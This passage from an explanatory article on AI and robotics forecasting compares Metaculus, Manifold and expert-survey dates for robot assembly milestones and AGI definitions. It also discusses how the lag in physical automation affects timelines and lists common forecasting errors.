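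| Milestone | Estimate | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Commercially available robots build IKEA furniture on their own | November 2029 | 32 |
| Commercially available robots build a personal computer on their own | February 2030 | 23 |
| General-purpose robots build a small house on their own | August 2032 | 16 |

In June, the forecast on Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* was August 2030, six months later than the October estimate. In February, Rivière and Denain found that robots could do only parts of furniture or PC assembly, so these forecasters expect commercial products about four years after that review. The questions leave each forecaster to decide how much data such products will require. The numbers are also unstable because few people answered.

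### How definitions hide the lag

A date for "AGI" may leave out all physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked about AI that outperforms a top-10% professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI exists before 2100. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) in 2047.

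The AGI definition covers every non-physical occupation, so a plumbing robot would have no bearing on whether it is met. The physical target is less demanding in scope, since it requires automating only half of manual hours, so a forecaster can't assume that physical automation must come after 2050.

FutureSearch tracks how researchers' forecast dates change over time using a similar definition, which covers most "purely cognitive labor". Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, uses a definition that includes physical work. In an interview with Collier, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she says she is interested in AI that could run its own factories, mines and robots without human help. A forecast date for such AI already includes the physical lag, so adding the lag again would count it twice.

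Two Metaculus questions seem to isolate the lag. An older copy of the "weakly general" question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, lists a conversation test, a language-reasoning test, a mathematics exam and a video game, but no robot test. The "first general AI system" question does include one. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies that question's criteria, requires a system that can assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions.

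| Date of estimate | Weakly general AI | General AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5.7 years |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | 4.2 years |
| Late October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3.2 years |

The October 2025 figures come from a saved copy of the question that Anthony (2020) wrote, and the latest figures come from Metaculus. The gap is only a rough guide, partly because it shrank by two and a half years in twelve months.

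The general question also requires a two-hour conversation test with hostile judges, an exam across many subjects and a set of programming problems, so some of the gap is time for those tests. But the gap leaves out the time needed for reliability, factories and installation, because one successful model car is enough. Those three take more than eight years in the fast case above.

### Common errors

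- Counting a company's demonstration as capability. Epoch AI warns that a task that looks solved in a demonstration can be brittle in deployment. Investment is no better as evidence. State of AI, which publishes yearly AI predictions, got its forecast of humanoid funding wrong when investment rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025, and it is still waiting to see whether customers keep using the robots after pilot projects.

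- Extending the humanoid trend from a tiny base. Output of 16,000 in 2025, doubling every six months, would reach a billion a year in 2033. Denain and Rivière trust the slower trend for four-legged robots more, because customers already buy those for inspection and security.

- Relying on one reference class. Wartime production suggests that output could more than triple every year after a jump in demand. Brooks offers a slower comparison in the Falcon 9 rocket, whose total launches grew 38% a year for eight years, which he considers very fast for a complex technology. If humanoid output grew at 38% a year from 50,000 in 2026, it would take until about 2052 to reach the 214 million a year that the fast case needs in 2035. Rockets have far fewer buyers than robots would, so this is probably too slow, but a forecaster who used only the wartime cases would never see how much the choice matters.
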